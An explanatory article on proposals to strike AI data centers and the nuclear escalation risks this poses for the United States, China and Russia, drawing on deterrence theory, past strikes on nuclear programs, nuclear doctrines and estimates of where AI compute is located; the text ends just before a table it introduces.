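# Escalation risks of striking AI infrastructure in nuclear-armed states

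## Proposals to strike AI data centers, and what changes when the target has nuclear weapons

Since 2023, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed that governments be ready to stop a dangerous AI project by force. Most of them would try diplomacy, sabotage and cyberattacks first. The last step is a kinetic strike, an attack with missiles, bombs or drones, on the data centers where developers train their models. The projects these writers have in mind are mostly in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, as does Russia. An attack on the territory of any of the three could lead to escalation, in which each side responds with greater force, and could end in nuclear war.

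A frontier AI project is an effort to train the most capable models of its day. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Compute usually means the chips used to train and run AI models and the data centers that house them.

### Why enforcement plans start with data centers

A developer makes a frontier model in a training run, a very long calculation divided among specialized chips working in parallel. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) puts the number of chips at many thousands for current frontier training. That many chips need a lot of space and power. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an AI Frontiers essay defending threats against such projects, adds that the hardware costs billions of dollars and gives off so much heat that owners cannot easily put it underground,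 out of reach of ordinary bombs.

Chips are easier to find and control than the other ingredients of AI. They are physical and scarce, and few companies make the best ones, whereas an algorithm is an idea and a trained model can be stolen as a computer file. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares chips with uranium, which states have tried to control to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Large data centers are the obvious place to look for a government that wants to know who is training a very powerful model and to be able to stop it.

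Barnett and Scher warn that this visibility could fall if training methods change. Most American and Chinese data centers are within their own country's borders. According to *Data Center Warfare*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, this shields them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

### What the proposals say

The best-known proposal to strike AI data centers is Eliezer Yudkowsky's. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. In a March 2023 essay in TIME magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use, and tracking of every advanced chip sold, with no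 exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, other states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

He then argued that diplomats should say openly that preventing extinction from AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange if that is what it takes to reduce the number of large training runs. He called for states to go through with an airstrike even where nuclear retaliation is possible. He did not call for any state to use nuclear weapons, although some readers understood him that way.

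Whether that is reasonable depends on a comparison of risks. Suppose a strike lowers the chance of human extinction by *q* and raises the chance of a nuclear war by *r*. Someone who counts only expected deaths will favor the strike if *q* times the deaths from extinction is greater than *r* times the deaths from the war. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in a 2022 *Nature Food* paper that famine after a full war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion. On those figures, *q* must exceed about 0.6 times *r*. The threshold falls if the war is smaller, and much further for anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain on the present course, so his *q* is high. A reader who puts the danger at a few percent, or who doubts that bombing one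 site would hold back a determined state for long, has a far smaller *q* and can reject the strike without disputing his claims about war.

MIRI's later work still proposes using force to enforce a treaty. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, imagine a state that builds an unmonitored data center after the great powers have agreed to a ban. The others first explain their fear and ask the state to stop. If it refuses, they destroy the site by sabotage, cyberattack or conventional airstrike, even if the state threatens nuclear retaliation.

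Barnett and Scher, who work on MIRI's governance team, sort possible futures into four scenarios and rate the risk of war in each. They favor an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means for a coordinated halt, and rate its war risk low. They rate the risk high in a world where rivals hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The low rating applies to a future in which the main powers have already agreed, so it helps little with the hardest case, a nuclear-armed state that stays out.

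In a March 2025 paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that does not rely on a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed itself. They argue that if a state rushes to build superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the state keeps control, it may gain what the paper calls a strategic monopoly on power, leaving rivals subject to its will. Rivals have reason to sabotage the project in either case, and the expectation of sabotage should discourage any state from trying.

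The paper describes possible interference that escalates from espionage to covert sabotage of a training run, then open cyberattack, then kinetic attacks on data centers if those measures fail, and finally broader hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic attacks will probably be unnecessary. They want governments to agree in advance on an escalation ladder (a shared list of these steps), build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside the centers to avoid false alarms.

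MAIM is meant to describe the existing relationship between rivals, and it applies in both directions, so an American project would be as open to attack as a Chinese one. Barnett and Scher think this requires an awkward level of security, with each project secure enough to keep its models from terrorists but insecure enough for rival governments to watch it and break in. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* recasts the theory as a short chain of claims, which makes a weak link easier to see. Great powers may well fear for their survival if a rival gets superintelligence first, but the theory also needs them to respond with force, and a very frightened government can still decide that attacking a nuclear power is worse.

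The most recent notable proposal comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, is deputy director of the CNAS Indo-Pacific program and was a national security official in the Obama administration. He asks what Washington and Beijing would do if AGI were imminent or already existed. He makes no forecast, although some press accounts said he assumed AGI was inevitable.

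Stokes makes nine recommendations, and none calls for bombing. The relevant one is that policymakers rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China. He discusses force when analyzing what a "laggard state" might do about a rival that is ahead. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes begins there with physical infiltration and cyberattack, and thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him describing missiles and bombs as the "final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to cause escalation.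 He includes preventive strikes, before China has AGI, among the possibilities.

So "last resort, worth studying now" is a fair summary of Stokes's position, which the headlines overstated. He allows that the arrival of AGI may be neither a single event nor observable, in which case no one could tell when the time for a last resort had come. Another gap, noted in Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news summary, is that he does not work through how China would probably respond to the bombing.

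### Prevention and preemption, deterrence and compellence

All of these proposals concern preventive strikes. A preventive strike aims to stop a danger that may grow later, while a preemptive strike answers an attack that the striking state believes is about to begin. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an angry reply to CNAS in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls the strikes "preemptive" although they are plainly preventive. Many international lawyers accept some right to preempt an imminent attack, but few accept a right to prevent a distant one. A state considering a preventive strike also has time to try alternatives, and its forecast of the danger may be wrong.

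A second distinction, from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), is between deterrence and compellence. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop an act from starting, while compellence is a threat meant to make an opponent stop or undo something already under way. Schelling thought compellence was harder because the opponent has to give way in public and on a deadline, whereas a deterred state can do nothing and claim it never intended to act. MAIM is labeled deterrence, but the large AI companies have been building toward AGI for years, and a demand that one of them shut down a training run in progress is compellence. Whether anyone would believe either threat against a nuclear power is a separate problem.

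### Earlier strikes on nuclear programs

States have bombed technology they feared, mainly in Israeli and American counterproliferation strikes, which are meant to stop a state from acquiring nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. None of the targeted states had nuclear weapons.

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli bombers and six escorts destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq, then in the first year of its war with Iran, did not retaliate militarily, and the UN Security Council condemned Israel unanimously. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid worked. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that it pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret nuclear weapons program.

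On 6 September 2007, about eight Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and did not retaliate. Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018, partly to avoid publicly humiliating Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, which might have forced him to respond. The loss of a large commercial data center would probably be impossible to keep quiet.

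Iran retaliated when Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025. On 13 June, Israel sent some 200 aircraft against about 100 targets, including nuclear sites, air defenses and the homes of commanders and scientists. Over twelve days, Iran fired roughly 550 ballistic missiles and about 1,000 drones at Israel, killing around thirty people. The United States joined on 22 June with more than 125 aircraft, including seven B-2 bombers, and hit three nuclear sites. The next day, Iran gave notice before launching fourteen missiles at an American air base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

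In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechRadar reports that the attack knocked some American military capabilities offline. Iran struck the data centers as part of the wider war, not to stop a superintelligence project. They were American-owned but in third countries within Iran's range.

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the victim's response seems to have depended on the size of the attack and on its ability to retaliate. Iraq and Syria each lost one building, and neither was in a good position to hit back. Iran had missiles, and it faced a campaign against its leaders and defenses as well as its laboratories. None of the victims could threaten the attacker's existence.

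### What nuclear weapons change

The most obvious change is the damage that the target can do in return. A state has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Russia and the United States have had one for decades, with thousands of warheads each on land, at sea and in the air. China's force is smaller but growing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated it at about 600 warheads in January 2025, and part of it moves on trucks and submarines that an attacker would struggle to find. Nuclear use is not the most likely reply to a conventional strike, and China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. But an attacker on a Chinese or American data center could not estimate its worst case and live with it, as an attacker on Osirak could.

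The target may also misread the strike. Syria had no nuclear forces to protect when it was struck in 2007. A government in Beijing, Moscow or Washington that sees missiles heading for its territory has to decide within minutes whether they are meant for a data center or for its command posts and nuclear weapons, and it has only the attacker's word that the attack will stop at the data center.

The value the target places on the program also matters. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that nuclear deterrence matters more in this contest than AGI does. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, whoever builds it first will not rule the world, because others can still threaten nuclear retaliation. If AGI undermines deterrence, states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate. On this view, a state has little need to bomb a rival's data centers while it trusts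 its own nuclear forces, and a pressing need only when AI seems about to make those forces useless.

That reasoning applies to the fear of domination but not to Yudkowsky's fear of an AI system that no one controls, because nuclear weapons would not deter such a system. Here too, much depends on what the target believes. A government that shared his fear would have reason to close its own project without being bombed, while one that did not would see a strike as an attempt to take away what might be its most valuable asset. The more a rival was willing to risk to destroy the project, the more it would seem worth defending.

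## Would a nuclear-armed state treat its AI program as a vital interest?

A vital interest is one a state would fight a major war and run a nuclear risk to protect, whether or not its leaders call it vital. For an interest that is important but not vital, a state will spend money, impose sanctions or accept a small clash, but it will not risk a nuclear exchange. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the United States could not credibly threaten a nuclear strike over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because Americans had too little at stake to accept a Russian counterstrike.

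Other interests are symbolic, and matter because of what people would conclude if they were lost. West Berlin had little military value to the United States, and American troops could not have held it for long, but American presidents risked war over it because they thought allies would stop trusting American promises if it fell. AI could acquire this kind of value too. Bill Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025) notes that the nuclear and space races took on ideological meaning and prestige well beyond their contribution to military power, and argues that moral questions of similar weight depend on the AI race. Symbolic interests are hard to measure in advance, since a government might care little about one data center until a foreign air force publicly destroys it.

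### The balance of resolve

In a crisis between two nuclear powers, the side losing the conventional fight can still threaten nuclear use. The political scientist James Fearon compares such a crisis to an auction in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or limited nuclear damage, and the side willing to accept more prevails. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, such conflicts were more like wrestling matches, which the stronger party could win even if it cared less. How much each side cares relative to the other is called the balance of resolve, and the side with more at stake tends to hold out longer.

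In a simple model, a state that values its AI program more will accept a higher risk of nuclear war to defend it. Suppose a government gains *V* if it stands firm and the other side gives way, loses *C* if nuclear war follows, and gets nothing if it backs down. If the chance of war is *p*, standing firm is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC*, so the government should stand firm as long as *p* is below *V*/(*V* + *C*). Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, called this threshold the "critical risk" in lectures in 1959. If each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war, an attacker that values stopping an AI project at 5 will accept a risk of about 5 percent. A defender that values resisting the attack at 20 will accept about 17 percent, so the attacker should give way first.

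Fearon's example is North Korea. The United States has far more warheads and a much larger economy, but it has not been able to make the Kim family give up its nuclear weapons. The family cares more about staying in power than Washington cares about removing it. The size of the arsenals may matter too. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig examined 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to prevail. He also found some evidence that political stakes affect the outcome. The sample is small, and several of the pairs come from the same crisis, so the study is weak evidence that an American lead in warheads would make Beijing back down over an attack on its own territory.

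An attacking government that believed an AI project would cause human extinction might value stopping it as highly as avoiding nuclear war. On the numbers above, its threshold would be 50 percent, higher than that of most defenders. But the defender cannot observe this belief directly. If Beijing thought talk of extinction was a cover for keeping China behind, it would expect Washington to back down at a low level of risk, and both governments could keep escalating, each believing the other was about to stop.

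How much the defender would value its project is harder to judge. The case for considering a frontier AI project a vital interest is that it underpins economic and military power, could decide whether a state's nuclear forces remain secure, and is on the state's own territory.

### Economic and military power

The US government has come closest to accepting the first premise. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how key members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, summarizes the planners' view as being that the winner will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete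 Hegseth signed a military AI strategy that, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, holds that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly.

Some of this language comes from companies with a commercial interest in it. The Wire China notes that AI firms have used the fear of losing to China to argue for new energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data. But companies are also spending heavily. Kyle Chan, a China technology analyst, told a House committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year, and those plans have since grown. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. Most of the American money is private, however, so it is better evidence of what investors hope to earn than of what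 a president would risk in a war.

The main objection is that AI capability does not turn into power by itself. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI itself, and political effects that follow from these. In each case, a state would have to put the technology to use at an acceptable cost, which it would sometimes fail to do. Fearon adds that a new weapon design still needs factories, production lines and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other. He also argues that even enormous economic growth would not let a state take territory from a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, a state that fell behind in AI would suffer a serious loss but remain safe from conquest, so its AI program seems more like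 an important interest than a vital one.

Chinese policy gives this objection more support than American policy does. CNAS considers four interpretations of whether Beijing is pursuing AGI and concludes that a messy, still-changing mix of all four fits best. It finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's AI priorities but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. The American Enterprise Institute's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) likewise holds that Chinese policymakers care far more about spreading useful AI through the economy in the near term than about AGI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this reading, since it set targets for the use of AI devices and agents (above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030) but no date for building AGI. A month earlier, Xi Jinping had publicly asked whether every province really needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric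 vehicles.

Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic technology. CSIS describes a top-level Communist Party commission for science and technology, created in 2023, and a national network meant to pool computing power. In the same analysis, CSIS suggests that China would hide a breakthrough until it was complete, so its public targets may be a poor guide to its aims. In its *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, the Institute for the Study of War interprets China's expanded mobilization law as a sign that the Chinese military expects to rely heavily on civilian technology in a war.

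The emphasis on adoption also matters less to an attacker than to a negotiator. If Beijing cares little about AGI, it may be more willing to give up a particular training run in a negotiation. But the large data centers that train models can also run them for factories, hospitals and banks, so if someone bombed them, Beijing would still lose the buildings, the chips and the services that depend on them.

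Russia has much less to lose. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and in November 2025 he called domestic AI models a matter of technological sovereignty. But Russian developers, chiefly the bank Sber and the internet company Yandex, are well behind the American and Chinese leaders and have little access to the best chips. For now, a rival has almost no reason to bomb Russian data centers to stop AGI. If one did, Moscow would be reacting almost entirely to the attack on its territory rather than to the loss of AI capability.

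### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that superintelligent AI could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib note that the first country to do this could soon be the only one with usable nuclear weapons. A state that believed this was possible would have a vital interest in its own AI program, because the program might keep its nuclear forces safe.

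Fearon thinks AI is very unlikely to let a state escape nuclear retaliation. That would take either a first strike that destroyed the opponent's whole arsenal or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stocks at about the same time, with thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand. Even with only 100 targets and an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker would destroy all of them only about 37 percent of the time. Real chances would not be independent, and no one would know them in advance, which is a large part of Fearon's argument. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon cites, goes further, arguing that combining the sensor data needed to find the weapons may be too hard for any computer.

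A perfect defense would have similar problems. An opponent could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver bombs by sea or by smuggling. Fearon notes that Russia's worries about American missile defenses seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. If better sensors made the oceans transparent, a country could keep its missile submarines in a large lake.

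Goldstein and Salib are less certain than Fearon. They agree that the weapons are simple and not connected to networks, and that seawater limits how far a submarine's noise can carry, but they think AI might be able to attack the systems that send launch orders. They also say a frightened government might try to protect itself by giving more commanders the authority to launch, or by building a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps canceling it. Either step would raise the risk of an accidental war, even if the AI threat turned out to be imaginary.

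Fearon has the better argument about large, well-hidden arsenals. The argument is weaker for China, whose force is smaller, and it does not establish what leaders would believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on leaders' expectations, and Miles Brundage warns that a state which thought a rival was about to neutralize its deterrent might feel it had to strike first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a RAND exercise in which participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response than the others did. This is modest evidence because they were players in a simulation, but the same belief could make a real government defend its project harder.

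It also matters whether the attacker has stopped its own AI work. If the United States bombed Chinese data centers while American companies kept training models, Beijing could read the attack as a step toward disarming China. In March 2026, Chinese Defense Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that China opposed using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance" (TRT World, *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits in war*). He was responding to news about the Pentagon's demands on American AI companies, and the criticism is standard for diplomats, but it expresses the fear one would expect. Beijing would have less reason for that fear if the strike enforced a treaty that also bound the attacker, but MAIM does not require the attacker to stop its own AI work.

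### Home territory

The 2011 white paper *China's Peaceful Development* lists Beijing's "core interests" as sovereignty, national security, territorial integrity, national reunification, the political system and social stability, and the basic conditions for economic and social development. Bombing a data center in China would violate the country's sovereignty whatever the building contained. AI itself would probably fall under economic and social development, the vaguest item. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that even if the United States lost the AGI race, its nuclear threats would probably remain credible against an invasion of American territory, though they would not be credible against Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

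An air raid kills people and destroys property, but unlike an invasion, it leaves the government in control of its territory. Even when Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and held part of it for months, Russia fought back with conventional forces and did not use nuclear weapons. That comparison has limits, since Ukraine cannot destroy the Russian state and the United States can. A government hit by a nuclear superpower would have to consider what might follow the raid.

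This is the strongest of the three premises, and it concerns the bombing of the data center rather than the data center itself. A state might give up a training run in exchange for a similar concession from its rival, as it would with other important interests. It would be far less willing to let a rival bomb its territory whenever the rival dislikes what is being built there. An attack on their territory would also give all three nuclear powers, including Russia, a reason to fight back, although this does not by itself show that they would use nuclear weapons.

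### Chinese reactions to the CNAS report

Chinese media coverage of the August 2026 CNAS report was mostly about territory and war, and less about AGI. Global Times wrote in September that because both countries are nuclear powers, the meaning of a strike on Chinese data centers "needs no elaboration". It compared the use of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and said China "will not let this fantasy succeed". Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, and its commentary often goes further than official statements. It does not set policy, and the article does not specify any military response.

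Hu Xijin, former editor-in-chief of the Global Times, argued that China should treat a strike on its AI infrastructure as a declaration of war, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. He wanted China to hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific first, then targets in the United States, and suggested putting a conventional warhead on an intercontinental missile. He also called for China to pass 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. His stated aim was to prevent a war by showing resolve. Although he is hawkish, the retaliation he proposed was conventional. He holds no office, and his post is evidence only of the nationalist mood.

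A calmer article in Chinese Press, a Chinese-language outlet in Canada, noted that a think tank's report is not an American government decision. It argued that technological competition does not justify war, and cited William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who said it would be extremely reckless to launch a strike based on how data centers might or might not be used.

On 9 September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called Chinese AI the product of technological self-reliance and said that China and the United States, as AI powers, should cooperate, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in *中国外交部：中美都是AI大国 应加强合作*. On 14 September, asked about American AI companies that had described Chinese AI as a threat, the spokesman Guo Jiakun said that spreading such a narrative served no one's interests, according to China.com. In these statements, neither spokesperson said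 how China would respond to the bombing of a data center.

Mao's remarks came out of a commercial dispute over American claims that Chinese firms had copied American models, and Beijing did make a threat in that dispute. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that Beijing warned of firm countermeasures if Washington used the claims to suppress Chinese AI companies. This is the language of trade retaliation, which fits an important interest rather than a vital one.

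Beijing has also responded to cyberattacks with words, at least in public. In Global Times' *China rejects US cyber smear*, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the United States of penetrating China's National Time Service Center and preparing for large-scale destructive operations against Chinese infrastructure, and he asked for dialogue. If the accusation is true, China did not respond militarily to intrusions into a sensitive site, which suggests that the early steps of MAIM are less likely to lead to war than bombing is. But the intrusions Lin described had not destroyed anything, and China might respond differently to sabotage that wrecked a major training run.

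### Would a strike meet the wording of the nuclear doctrines?

Nuclear doctrines describe the circumstances in which a government says it might use nuclear weapons. They are partly messages to opponents, and no leader has to follow them, but they give some idea of whether each state would count a strike on data centers alone among those circumstances.

Putin approved Russia's revised principles on nuclear deterrence on 19 November 2024. The previous version, from 2020, allowed nuclear use against conventional aggression that threatened the existence of the state. The new one lowers the threshold to aggression that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. A limited raid on data centers would probably not qualify, since Russia would keep its territory and its government.

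Another clause covers attacks on critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. It does not cover an ordinary commercial data center, but it might cover one that carried military communications.

Under the most troubling clause, Russia may consider nuclear use when it has reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that are crossing its border. The clause does not mention the target, so a large enough strike on data centers could meet its terms before Moscow knew what the missiles would hit. The text does not define "massive", and a separate clause on ballistic missiles does not require the launch to be massive.

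Russia has not treated these clauses as automatic triggers. On the day Putin signed the document, Ukraine fired American-made ballistic missiles into Russia's Bryansk region. In March 2025, Russia said it had shot down 337 Ukrainian drones in one night. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons. The document lists conditions under which Russia could use them, but the president decides whether to do so. He would find it harder to dismiss a similar number of missiles from the United States.

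American wording is looser. In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances" in defense of vital interests. It said these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure, or on nuclear forces and their command systems. Large data centers are infrastructure, so a Chinese or Russian strike on them could qualify if the president judged it significant enough. The Biden administration's 2022 review dropped these examples but kept the references to extreme circumstances and vital interests. It said that nuclear weapons also deter "a narrow range" of other attacks with strategic consequences. A single raid on a data center would be hard to fit into that range, but a campaign that crippled the American economy might fit.

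The second Trump administration's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 promised to modernize the nuclear forces and never to submit to nuclear blackmail, but it listed no new circumstances for nuclear use. The administration's National Security Strategy of late 2025 included American leadership in AI technology and standards among the country's "core, vital national interests". Even read together with the 2022 review, this does not necessarily put AI under nuclear protection, because the same list includes a Western Hemisphere stable enough to discourage mass migration, and few people think Washington would risk a nuclear war over that.

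China has the most clearly worded policy. It pledges not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances, and it repeated this pledge in its November 2025 arms control white paper. Under the pledge, a conventional strike on data centers would not justify a nuclear response, however many it destroyed.

It is disputed whether China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first would hold. In July 2005, a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, told foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States fired precision weapons at Chinese territory. He said he was giving his personal view, and the government did not change its policy. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), found that Chinese strategists had debated exceptions to the pledge and that China had left some ambiguity about how it would respond to conventional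 attacks on its nuclear forces.

According to the Pentagon's 2024 report on Chinese military power, China would probably consider nuclear use after a conventional attack that threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or command systems, or that came close to the effects of a nuclear strike. Beijing rejects such readings. Destroying a few data centers would fall far short of the effects of a nuclear strike. But it could come closer to threatening China's nuclear forces if Chinese leaders believed they needed those data centers to keep American AI from finding their submarines and missile trucks.

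## How dispersed and protected AI compute is, and how large a strike would have to be

Russian and American doctrine both give a president more grounds to consider nuclear weapons after a large conventional attack than after a small one. So the danger of striking AI infrastructure depends partly on how many data centers the attacker would have to destroy.

Each additional site requires the attacker to send a larger force. To reach targets deep inside a defended country, an air force usually attacks radars, missile batteries and airfields first. The same defenses protect command posts and nuclear forces, so losing them leaves the defender more vulnerable to a much worse attack. More sites also mean more deaths, among pilots and air defense crews as well as the people who work in the buildings. The raid on Osirak killed eleven people. Iran reported more than a thousand deaths from the twelve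 days of bombing in June 2025, which also targeted its commanders and scientists.

A raid on one site may be over before the defender can respond, and the attacker can truthfully say that it has finished. An attack on dozens of sites would probably last days. The defender would have to choose a response while the bombing continued, without knowing where it would stop, and the early hours would look much like the start of a general war. American plans to bomb Soviet missile sites in Cuba in 1962 grew into this larger kind of attack as planners added air defenses and airfields.

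The American raid on Iran in June 2025 gives a rough sense of scale. It used more than 125 aircraft against three sites, after Israel had spent over a week destroying Iranian air defenses. That figure can't simply be multiplied by the number of data centers, because some of the Iranian sites were deep underground and most of the aircraft were there to support the bombers. But China and Russia have much stronger air defenses than Iran had, and China has few conventional forces that can reach the American interior.

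### Where the compute is

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. In late 2026, its *Data centers* covered 99 sites, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Some sites have less than 50 megawatts. The five largest, all in the United States, have between about 640 and 1,250 megawatts each and together make up 28 percent of the computing capacity.

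Epoch AI's list of data centers leaves out a lot of compute because centers under 100 megawatts are easy to miss. Epoch's *Methodology* estimates that the listed sites hold 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch estimates national shares from customs records and figures for domestic chip production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for other countries.

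If compute is proportional to power, these figures imply that the five largest sites hold roughly 13 percent of the world's AI compute and 18 percent of America's. The American share could be anywhere from 12 to 31 percent because Epoch is uncertain how much it has missed, and it may be somewhat higher still because the newest sites tend to have more efficient chips. Not all 99 sites are American, but even if they were, they would hold about 64 percent of American compute on the central estimate, so destroying them all would leave more than a third intact. At the top of Epoch's range, however, they would hold nearly all of it.

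In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the biggest planned site would have more than 2,200 megawatts by 2028. The Modern War Institute essay on data centers warns that much of a country's economy could come to depend on a few dozen such campuses. So far, though, the largest site's share of world AI compute seems to have stayed roughly constant. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of world AI compute at 3.3 times a year since 2022, which is also a doubling about every seven months.

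China has less compute, and it seems to be in many smaller centers. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the private intelligence firm Strider and the Washington nonprofit SCSP, cites an analyst at a government-linked Chinese institute who counted more than 250 AI data centers finished or under construction by mid-2024. Strider itself identified 207, including two abroad. Of the 207, 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced. Every region except Tibet had at least one, but ten regions had more than half.

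Few of these centers could train a frontier model. Strider found capacities for 184 of them, which total about 750 exaflops, or about 4 exaflops each. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. If the figures refer to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese figures for AI computing usually do, the average center matches about 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the largest American site has the equivalent of about 1.5 million. China's larger centers are closer to that scale but still far behind. Epoch estimates that a large Huawei data center in China has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest. China is also building bigger ones. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order* describes reports of a site of about one gigawatt for the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028.

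Outsiders know much less about Chinese compute than about American compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats public figures for China as lower bounds. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch's data, shows that only three of the 86 sites listed in September 2026 were Chinese, but that count reflects what open sources reveal, not how many sites China has. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute through 2025, and their owners have good reason to hide where they are. The US government has better information than Epoch, but it would probably still miss some of this compute. An attacker unsure how much it had missed might add doubtful sites to its target list, which would make the strike larger.

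Epoch does not give a separate figure for Russia, which is among the countries that share the remaining 18 percent. An attack on Russia's AI capacity could probably be small.

### How many sites a strike would have to hit

The more widely a country disperses its compute, the more sites an attacker must destroy. Suppose a country divides its compute equally among *N* sites, every attack destroys its site completely, and the owner neither moves nor replaces any chips. To remove 80 percent of the compute, the attacker must destroy 0.8*N* sites, rounded up to a whole number. The table also covers a less equal case, in which the largest fifth of the sites holds half the compute and the others share the rest equally.

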